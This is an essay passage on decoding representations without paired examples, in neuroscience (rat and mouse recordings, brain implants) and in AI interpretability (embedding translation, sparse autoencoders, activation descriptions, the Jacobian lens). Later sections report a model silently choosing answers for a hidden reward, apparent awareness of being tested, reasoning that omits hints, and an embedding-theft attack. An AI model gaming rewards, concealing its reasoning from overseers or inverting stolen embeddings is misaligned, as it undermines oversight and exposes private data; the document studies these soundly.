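Curto and Itskov tested this idea on simulated rats in square enclosures with zero to four holes. Each simulation had 70 place cells. With little noise, the program found the right number of holes nearly every time. When a tenth of each cell's spikes came at random moments, it was still right more than half the time.

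They also estimated the distance between two places by counting how many cells the places had in common. With 90 cells, the average error was less than 4 percent of the enclosure's width, or about 4 centimetres for an enclosure a metre wide. The errors grew quickly if the fields' sizes varied too much. The method also assumes that each field stays in the same place, has a simple shape without dents, and doesn't depend on which way the rat is facing. Curto and Itskov say this is generally true of the relevant cells when a rat explores a familiar open space, but they built these properties into their simulations.

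The resulting map has no scale. The review *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* explains that one can recover the geometry by adding information about the size of the fields. Even then, distances alone don't determine the map's orientation or distinguish it from its mirror image.

The same analysis can sometimes show that a signal does not represent a flat space. When Curto and Itskov mixed activity from different enclosures, they always found holes of a kind that a flat floor can't have.

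### The head-direction ring

Researchers have read head direction in real mice in a similar way. Some cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, fire most when the head points in a particular direction. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings from this region in seven mice. They treated the activity of all the recorded cells at each moment as a point, and drew a growing ball around every point. Small gaps between the points soon closed, but one large hole stayed open, which showed that the points formed a ring.

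The researchers fitted a curve to the ring and marked it off in equal steps, like the degrees on a compass, so that they could read each moment of brain activity as an angle. This angle closely followed the measured direction of the mouse's head. It predicted the cells' firing better than the measured direction did, perhaps because the mouse's own sense of direction was sometimes slightly wrong. In one recording, the angle accounted for about 94 percent of the cells' tendency to vary together, which left little sign that the cells encoded anything else while the mouse was awake.

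To compare the two angles, the researchers had to choose which point on the ring was north and which way round was clockwise. Knowing the head's true direction at one moment would have settled which point was north. To settle which way was clockwise, they would have needed to know it at a second moment, when the head pointed neither the same way nor the opposite way. They also assumed that equal steps along the ring stood for equal turns of the head, which they confirmed only by comparing the result with real turns. If they hadn't known what these cells do, they couldn't have ruled out that the ring represented something else that repeats, such as the time of day or the stages of a stride.

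The ring was still there during REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. The mouse's head was no longer driving the signal, but the angle kept drifting at random. It spent about equal time in every direction, so a reader who had only the sleep recordings couldn't have found north by looking for the most common angle. In other stages of sleep, the points formed a cone because total firing also rose and fell. In those stages, the angle sometimes swept round about eight times as fast as when the mouse was awake.

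These angles are hard to check, since a sleeping mouse isn't facing the directions its brain activity suggests. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) therefore learned from REM sleep how each cell's firing varied with the angle, then used this to decode the head direction of awake mice, which can be checked. The decoding worked, except that, as usual, brain activity alone didn't determine which direction was north or which way was clockwise. So the cells seem to have the same relationships to one another in both states.

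*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* also reports reading the angle from a ring in another head-direction area during waking and REM sleep. The researchers built that ring from cells they had already identified as head-direction cells. Chaudhuri and colleagues used every cell they had recorded from the thalamus, so they relied less on paired examples.

### Finding out what a brain area keeps track of

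Chaudhuri and colleagues knew what to expect from the cells they studied, but Rubin and colleagues also tried to find out what an area represents when nobody is sure. They first tested their approach on the hippocampus, recording roughly 450 to 550 cells in each of four mice with head-mounted microscopes. The mice ran back and forth along a track about a metre long, with water at both ends.

A program placed moments with similar brain activity close together. They formed a few clusters, which followed one another in a regular cycle. One cluster appeared at two stages of the cycle, and a closer look showed that it was two clusters. The researchers then checked what the mice had been doing and found that the clusters corresponded to drinking at each end of the track, turning round at each end, and running in each direction. Within each running cluster, the moments formed a line, and each moment's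 position on the line matched the mouse's position on the track. The researchers still had to decide which end of the line corresponded to which end of the track.

The anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, showed a different structure. Drinking at either end of the track produced the same cluster of activity. While the mice ran, the activity depended on how far they had gone since the start of that run, regardless of direction. This distance explained 67 percent of the variation in activity, compared with 48 percent for time and 40 percent for speed and acceleration together. Nobody had previously reported this relationship in this area. A researcher who had trained a decoder to predict the mouse's position would probably have missed it, so looking for structure first can be useful, although someone must still compare that structure with behaviour.

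The same cells can also represent different things. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Some cells that fired at particular places when the rats walked around also fired at particular pitches during this task. A line traced by hippocampal activity could therefore represent positions on a track or pitches of a sound, and its shape would not show which.

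Rubin and colleagues also decoded one mouse's behaviour using another's. They matched the structures of the two animals' brain activity, then looked up what the second mouse had been doing when its brain was in the corresponding state. This required paired examples from the second mouse but none from the first. They warn that the method might fail in more complicated tasks, because two animals may solve the same problem in different ways.

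### Using a decoder on another day or in another animal

Brain implants also create a practical need for matching. An electrode may shift slightly or lose contact with a cell, so a decoder trained on Monday can be much less accurate a few weeks later. Users can train it again with new pairs, but this takes time. Researchers have therefore tried to translate the new activity into the form that the old decoder expects. Dabagia and colleagues compare several ways of doing this:

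| What the program matches | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The overall distribution of activity | The behaviour is similar in both recordings and uneven enough to align, and there are enough data |
| The main patterns of activity, using cells that appear in both recordings | Enough of the same cells are still there |
| Activity at corresponding moments | The researcher knows which moments correspond, for example because the animal repeats a carefully timed reach |
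| The way activity changes over time | One brain state leads to another in the same way in both recordings |

*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* tested two methods that adjust new brain activity until its distribution resembles that of the first day. Both made the old decoder significantly more accurate, but retraining it on new pairs usually worked better, especially after a long gap. One possible reason is that the monkeys had changed how they did the task. For example, a monkey can put its hand in the same place with its wrist at a different angle, which uses the muscles differently. If the original training data didn't include those movements, aligning the brain activity can't make up for their absence.

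A decoder can sometimes work in another animal too. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* describes decoders that were trained to predict hand movements from one animal's brain activity and then given another animal's activity, after a program had matched the two. *From monkeys to humans* reports a similar test with decoders that predict muscle activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored an average of 0.53 on another monkey, compared with 0.55 on the same monkey in a different session. The score on another monkey was about three quarters of what a decoder achieved within a single session.

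Matching moments between recordings still requires some information about the new recording. In *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments*, researchers adapted a decoder from an earlier day by comparing that day's brain activity with the new day's as the animal planned its reaches. They measured how accuracy varied with the number of new trials per target.

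In 2025 Guy Wilson and colleagues reported a way to recalibrate a brain-controlled cursor without asking the user to follow instructions. As the user moved the cursor normally, a program estimated which targets she had probably been aiming for, then retrained the decoder using those estimates as labels. If the cursor wanders up and to the right before stopping on a button, for example, the user was probably aiming for that button all along, so the program can pair the earlier brain activity with the direction from the cursor to the button. The researchers tested this with one participant over a month.

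Wilson and colleagues also found, in five years of recordings, that methods that match distributions failed over long periods. NoMAD, another method published in 2025, matches how activity changes over time as well as its distribution. In monkeys, it kept a decoder accurate for weeks or months without new labels.

In all these cases the researchers started with a decoder already trained on pairs, and used what they knew about the new activity to keep it working. That is much easier than starting without a trained decoder. If a decoder is only slightly inaccurate, the cursor still goes roughly where the user wants, so a program can usually identify the target. If the decoder reversed the user's intended movements, as in a mirror, the program might consistently pick the wrong target.

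### Whether the same could work for thoughts

Movements, positions and head directions suit these methods because a few numbers describe them, and small changes in those numbers usually go with small changes in brain activity. Researchers also know what shape to expect, since a head can turn in a full circle and a mouse on a track can only move along a line. They learned where in the brain to record through earlier experiments with paired examples.

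Word meanings are much more complicated. A rotation takes one number to specify in two dimensions and three in three dimensions, but 44,850 in the 300 dimensions a program might use to represent words. Programs have found such rotations between languages without a dictionary, but they had far more text to learn from than a person could hear in a scanner. The method would also work only if brain activity preserved most of the similarities between words.

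Kording suggested in 2017 that a program could transform a paralysed patient's brain activity "until it looks like language", without asking her to think of every word in turn. He thought this should be possible within a decade. He also worried that spy agencies might use the technique on people without their consent, since training the decoder would no longer require anyone's help.

Fluent output is now weaker evidence of a correct decoding, because language models can produce fluent sentences even from random noise. Kording's program would therefore need to use a fairly simple code that it could not adjust for each sentence. The researchers would then have to test whether that code also produced sensible text from recordings the program had not used to find it.

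The decoders that produced text in the previous section all depended on paired examples, even those that Tang and Huth transferred to new people. In 2023 Chaofei Fan and colleagues kept a brain-controlled handwriting system accurate for more than a year by using a language model to correct its output and treating the corrected text as new labels, but they too began with a decoder trained on pairs.

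According to Medical Xpress (2019), Fiete thinks that looking for simple shapes in brain activity could let researchers extract abstract representations, "potentially even thoughts and dreams". The recordings from sleeping mice give this some support, because researchers could follow a signal that no longer matched the outside world. But they knew the signal was about direction because they had seen it follow the head in awake mice. For a private thought about interest rates, there may be nothing similar to observe. The person could say what she was thinking about, but that would give the researchers a paired example.

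## Reading the internal signals of artificial networks

When someone fails to read a thought from a brain recording, the recording may be too limited, since a scanner averages over a huge number of cells and electrodes usually reach only a few hundred. A researcher with a copy of an artificial neural network can record every number it calculates, rerun it on exactly the same input, and change any number to see what difference it makes. She has much of what Lewis gave his interpreter, including facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. If she still can't tell what the numbers stand for, better instruments won't help.

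Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. They process the text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The last layer's activation determines how likely each possible next token is. An embedding, as in the programs that match words across languages, is also a list of numbers, but it can stand for a word, a whole text or a picture. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one thing, such as Texas. If activations had only two numbers, (2, 1) and (4, 2) would lie in the same direction, so both would contain the same feature, and the second would contain twice as much of it.

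### Translating embeddings without pairs

Two networks can give the same sentence completely different embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one network's embeddings into another's without having both networks' embeddings of any text. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but doesn't have the texts or the network that embedded them. The attacker knows the texts are in English and has a different network.

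Their method builds on the programs that match words across languages without a dictionary:

1. Collect up to a million embeddings from each network, using different texts for each.
2. Train a translator that converts both kinds of embedding into a shared format, and from there into either kind.
3. As those programs do, adjust the translator until other networks find it hard to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones.
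4. At the same time, make sure that an embedding translated there and back comes out almost unchanged, and that texts with similar embeddings still have similar ones after translation.

To test the translator, the researchers compared each translated embedding with the second network's embeddings of thousands of texts, including the original. The table shows how often the original text was the closest match when the two networks had different underlying designs.

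| What the researchers translated | Texts to choose from | Right text came first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia material like the training texts | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia material, to or from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The result in the first row is remarkable because guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries. Jha and colleagues also report how similar the translations were to the correct embeddings, but this measure can mislead. For one pair of networks, their translations had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and 95 percent of them identified the right text. A rival program's translations had an average similarity of 0.85 but almost never identified the right text. High similarity is possible without identification because an average of many embeddings can be fairly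 close to all of them without matching any one in particular.

The method needs a lot of data and some luck. With a million embeddings from one network, the translator found the right text 1 percent of the time when it had 10,000 embeddings from the other network, and 81 percent of the time when it had 50,000. Only three of 15 training runs on a pair of unrelated networks reached 80 percent in the time allowed, so the researchers trained several translators for each pair and kept the best. An attacker would need a way to recognise the best one without knowing the right answers.

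The researchers then used another program to turn translated embeddings back into text. From the embedding of an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval", it produced a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. They used a language model to classify the reconstructions of 50 emails, and up to 80 percent, depending on the networks, were classified as revealing something about the original. This is a generous test, because any information at all counted.

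The translator moves the embeddings into a space that the attacker already understands. He understands it because he can put any English sentence through his own network and see where it lands. The translation alone doesn't reveal what the embeddings mean. If he understood neither network, he would learn only that, for example, item 17 in one database was like item 4,052 in another.

### Matching pictures to words

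Jha and colleagues mostly compared networks that had learned from text. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match a network that processes pictures with one that processes words. They took ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes, and averaged the embeddings of the pictures in each, then did the same for short texts about each category. A program then searched for the pairing of pictures with words that best preserved the similarities between categories, much as the colour experiment did.

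With only ten categories, the program could find the best of the 3,628,800 possible pairings. Guessing would get 10 percent of categories right on average. With DINOv2, a network trained only on pictures, the program got 80 percent right on one set of pictures and 100 percent on another, using a different language model for each. The program also did better than chance with CLIP, but CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, so paired examples had already shaped its embeddings.

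The researchers had still used the correct categories to decide which pictures to average. In another test, a program sorted the pictures into ten groups by itself before matching the groups to words. The best combination of networks then gave 51 percent of pictures the right label, well above chance but far below what networks achieve when they learn from labelled pictures.

A pairing can preserve most of the similarities and still be mostly wrong. In one comparison, random pairings had an average mismatch of 1.81. The best possible pairing had a mismatch of 0.32 and was entirely correct. A faster program found a pairing with a mismatch of 0.53, but it got only 18.5 percent of the categories right.

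Larger sets were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairing to choose categories that the two networks arranged in similar ways. Their results show that some larger sets can be matched, but not that someone without the correct pairing could identify those sets. Symmetry can also make two pairings fit equally well, and some ideas, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart among pictures.

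### Do networks converge?

Both experiments drew on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola put forward in 2024. They suggested that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis is true, someone who understands one capable network might be able to read others by matching them to it.

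Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores whether or not they are more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the score from shuffled data. Suppose a picture network and a language network have a similarity of 0.40 when each picture is paired with its own caption, and 0.38 when the captions are shuffled. Almost none of the similarity then depends on what the pictures and captions are about. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in how the networks arrange items overall disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at matching distances.

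This contrast has no obvious interpretation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures of overall arrangement differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

Part of the similarity between trained models probably comes from their shared design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of different sizes and found that untrained ones, whose settings were still random, were more alike than trained ones. The models were most alike while processing the input, before they settled on an answer, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

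These results mean that a reader can't assume any two capable networks will match well enough to use one to read the other. They don't undermine the translations by Jha and colleagues, who checked whether each embedding led to the right text.

Even real convergence wouldn't settle what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what determines content, so it faces the disjunction problem, as does the simple causal theory of the frog's signal. If two networks both group pictures of wolves together because the wolves are standing in snow, their agreement doesn't show that either represents wolves.

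### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Most researchers who want to read activations find patterns within a single network and attach words to them, rather than matching one network with another.

The simplest tool is a probe, a decoder trained on activations. To test whether a network registers a sentence's tense, for example, a researcher trains a probe on the activations for sentences she has labelled as past or present. Because she supplied the labels, she can learn only about tense from the probe. *LatentQA* notes that ordinary probes output only a number or a single token, which limits what they can find. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information, just as a successful brain decoder doesn't show that the brain uses it.

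Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the set contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation could be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or just 5 times the third. Training favours using the third alone because that takes fewer directions. The method therefore assumes that only a few features are present at a time. This assumption lets it choose between different ways of breaking down the same activation, just as other assumptions let researchers separate loudness from pitch.

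At this stage the features have numbers but no names. They get their names as follows:

1. A researcher or a language model looks at the pieces of text that activated a feature most strongly.
2. They write a label for what the pieces have in common, such as "mentions of Texas".
3. Another program reads the label and predicts where else the feature will be active.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations and give the label a score.

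The first step uses paired examples, since the labeller sees each activation of the feature beside the text that caused it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a program that uses language models to write and score the labels, because people couldn't label millions of features by hand.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that a label can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies what the feature responds to. If every mention of Texas in the sample came from a news report about oil, "oil news" might score as well as "Texas". The labeller could find out which one the feature responds to only by trying texts that contain one without the other.

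### Models that describe activations in words

Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation in sentences. Researchers insert the activation into the model's input in place of a token, ask a question about it, and train the model to give the right answer. This requires activations paired with questions and known answers, which are scarce, so *LatentQA* generates the questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains the model on several kinds of question, including which tokens came just before or after the activation, and tests it on very different tasks, such as finding a secret word that another model has learned to hide. If the model can answer new kinds of question, it has learned more than a list of pairs, but it still learned to put activations into words from activations paired with known answers.

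Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to do without known answers. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and applied the method to three of them:

1. They took activations from ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a summary of the text up to that point.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study to turn the activations into the summaries, and another copy to turn the summaries back into activations.
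3. They then gave the first copy new activations without summaries. It described each one, and the second copy tried to rebuild the activation from the description.
4. Training rewarded descriptions that led to accurate rebuilding, but penalised the first copy for moving too far from the style it had learned in step 2.

After the second step, the rebuilt activations usually scored 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where always giving the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The score eventually reached 0.6 to 0.8.

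The word "unsupervised" in the title fits only the last two steps, because the first two use paired examples. Without these examples, the first copy wrote nonsense. Each summary in the pairs describes the preceding text, not the activation itself, so the pairs help the model start writing about activations but don't show it what each one encodes. Both copies had also learned English before the experiment began.

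The rebuilding test does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle have developed a private code in which "carrot" stood for a question about tax. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the sentences' ordinary meaning.

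Even so, the descriptions contained many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared only once. Training made the descriptions more informative but did not make false claims noticeably rarer. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they couldn't do that for claims about what the model was planning or suspected. In its public explanation of the method, Anthropic gives this as the reason for testing whether an activation can be reconstructed from its description.

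Šekrst and Geld object that this tests whether a description identifies the activation, not whether the description is correct. A librarian can find a book by its shelf mark without learning its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps, since removing true claims from a description harmed the rebuilding of the activation more than removing false ones did. But this difference was an average over many claims and was too unreliable to show whether any particular claim was true.

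### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026 another group, Gurnee and colleagues, took the labels from the words the model itself can produce, using a method they call the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the likelihood of every token, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one sentence. This gave them a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The lens compares an activation with these directions and lists the words that match best.

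The model's last layer already connects the activations to words that readers understand, so nobody has to label the activations. In the same way, someone can find out what the wire from the temperature gauge does by following it to the heater.

The lens detected words that the model didn't write. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

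They also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby". Over many such trials with different categories, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88 percent of the time.

They then measured the whole pattern of activity for a concept by asking the model to talk about it, and separated the part made of lens directions from the rest. That part usually accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variance. Swapping it put the new word among the five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest, scaled to the same strength.

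The researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changing them to change what the model says. The silent arithmetic is stronger evidence that the lens can show a step in the model's reasoning, because the model was copying a sentence and wrote neither number. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using these directions, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but did badly at more complex reasoning.

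What the lens can express accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. In its basic form, it can express only ideas that fit into a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists make little sense. It can also miss information that the model is using, so a word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the researchers asked the model for the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, it gave one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when they asked what part of speech the next word would be.

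### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

One way to check a reading method is to try it on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random settings. They found features there too, and automatic scoring rated the labels for those features about as highly as the labels for features in trained models.

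This can happen because the text has structure before it reaches the network. Even an untrained network first converts the token "rain" to the same list of numbers each time. A sparse autoencoder can learn a feature that is active for that token, and a labeller can correctly call it "the word rain", even though the network has learned nothing about rain. A high score for a label therefore means little without a comparison, such as the random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

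The features a sparse autoencoder finds can also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations, starting each from a different random point, and found that many of the features in one were missing from the others. Two researchers could therefore study the same network and get different lists of features.

### Several explanations of one network

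Working out the whole calculation, not just a list of features, might avoid such problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would give a single answer. They used networks that had learned simple logical tasks and were small enough that the researchers could examine every candidate explanation.

Researchers found several possible explanations of a network's behaviour at every stage of their analysis. More than one set of connections within the network could reproduce its behaviour, and one set could have several interpretations. Several procedures also matched the network's causes and effects, and a single procedure could match different parts of the network.

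Suppose a unit gives a high signal only when both of its inputs are high. If high means true, the unit calculates "and". If high means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it calculates "or". Someone who knows everything about the unit's behaviour still has to decide which reading to use. She could decide by finding out what the inputs stand for, but that requires looking beyond the unit itself.

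Large networks might have fewer equally good explanations than small ones because they have to handle more varied tasks, or they might have more because they have more parts to combine. Researchers can't repeat the test on a large language model because nobody can list every candidate explanation for one.

### What changing an activation adds

Researchers can rule out many explanations by changing the network and checking whether the result matches the explanation's prediction. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an experiment that Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When Lindsey's team replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which would have been unlikely if the label were wrong.

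One weakness of the experiment is that Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a substitute network, trained to imitate the original and designed to be easier to read. The two networks might reach the same answers in different ways. This is less of a worry because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, but that doesn't prove the original has a Texas feature of exactly the same kind. Tracing the steps also took a lot of work for each question.

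Researchers can also use descriptions in words to change a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the description of the activation suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some lines were odd. So the activation affected the rhyme, but the edit didn't give the model a complete new plan.

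They also found a case in which a description led to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian before anything in the message suggested it, as if the user's first language were "really" Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Like the tablet with pictures of pots, these examples supported the reading independently of the method that produced it.

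Such experiments can show that an activation affects what a network does without showing which of several descriptions of the activation is right. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found several procedures that each fitted the causal evidence from the same small network.

### From features to beliefs

A list of active features is far from an account of what a network believes or wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim for such an account, because beliefs and desires are central to how we explain people and will probably be central to explaining AI. He calls this task propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and people can believe it, want it to be true, or think it 70 percent likely. Chalmers proposes the challenge of thought logging,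 which means building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes toward propositions over time.

A useful log would need to record complete propositions. If the features for Ana, Ben and phoning are all active, the network may be representing that Ana phoned Ben or that Ben phoned Ana. To record which, researchers must find out how the network combines features as well as what each one stands for.

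The log would also have to record the network's attitude to each claim. A network that reads "The moon is made of cheese" presumably represents that claim in some way, but it may be treating it as a joke, a quotation or a mistake. Researchers could test this by looking at how the network uses the claim. If they change its supposed belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, its answers about the nearest river and the best train from London should change too. If only one sentence changes, they have altered an output without altering a belief, like Dennett's scientist, who tried to write into Tom's brain the belief that he had a brother in Cleveland and only got him to say so.

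An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard it is to read mental content from a model's activations. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included code showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions, or just make one kind of answer more likely.

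Researchers could help decide between these possibilities by making the same change after asking the model to earn as little as possible. The model should then choose even numbers if the change makes it believe they bring a penalty, but should still choose odd ones if the change only pushes it towards them. Lewis's interpreter faces the same difficulty with Karl's umbrella, since any action depends on both beliefs and desires. But an experimenter with a network can keep one fixed while she changes the other, at least if the model follows her instructions.

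The same caution applies when a description indicates that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic, so something in the activations tracks the difference. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might be tracking the artificial wording of the tests, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested.

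Chalmers also considers philosophical theories of what gives a state its content. Networks are easier to study than frogs in this respect, because their makers can record everything the networks learned from. On a theory like Millikan's, researchers could look for what an activation did that led the training process to preserve it. But they would first have to decide whether that theory is right and whether training gives an activation a function in the way natural selection does, and the record won't settle either question.

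### Reasoning written in ordinary words

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, because training can reward a correct answer without checking whether the written reasoning led to it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Words in the reasoning may also lose their normal meaning. Bronson Schoen and colleagues reported in the same year that OpenAI's model o3 used words such as "watchers" and "illusions" in ways that were hard to understand. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem to human introspection, since people can also sincerely explain their behaviour in ways that don't match what caused it. Someone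 who knows English can make a good first guess at what a written step means, but to find out whether the model's answer depended on that step, she would have to change it and see whether the answer changed.
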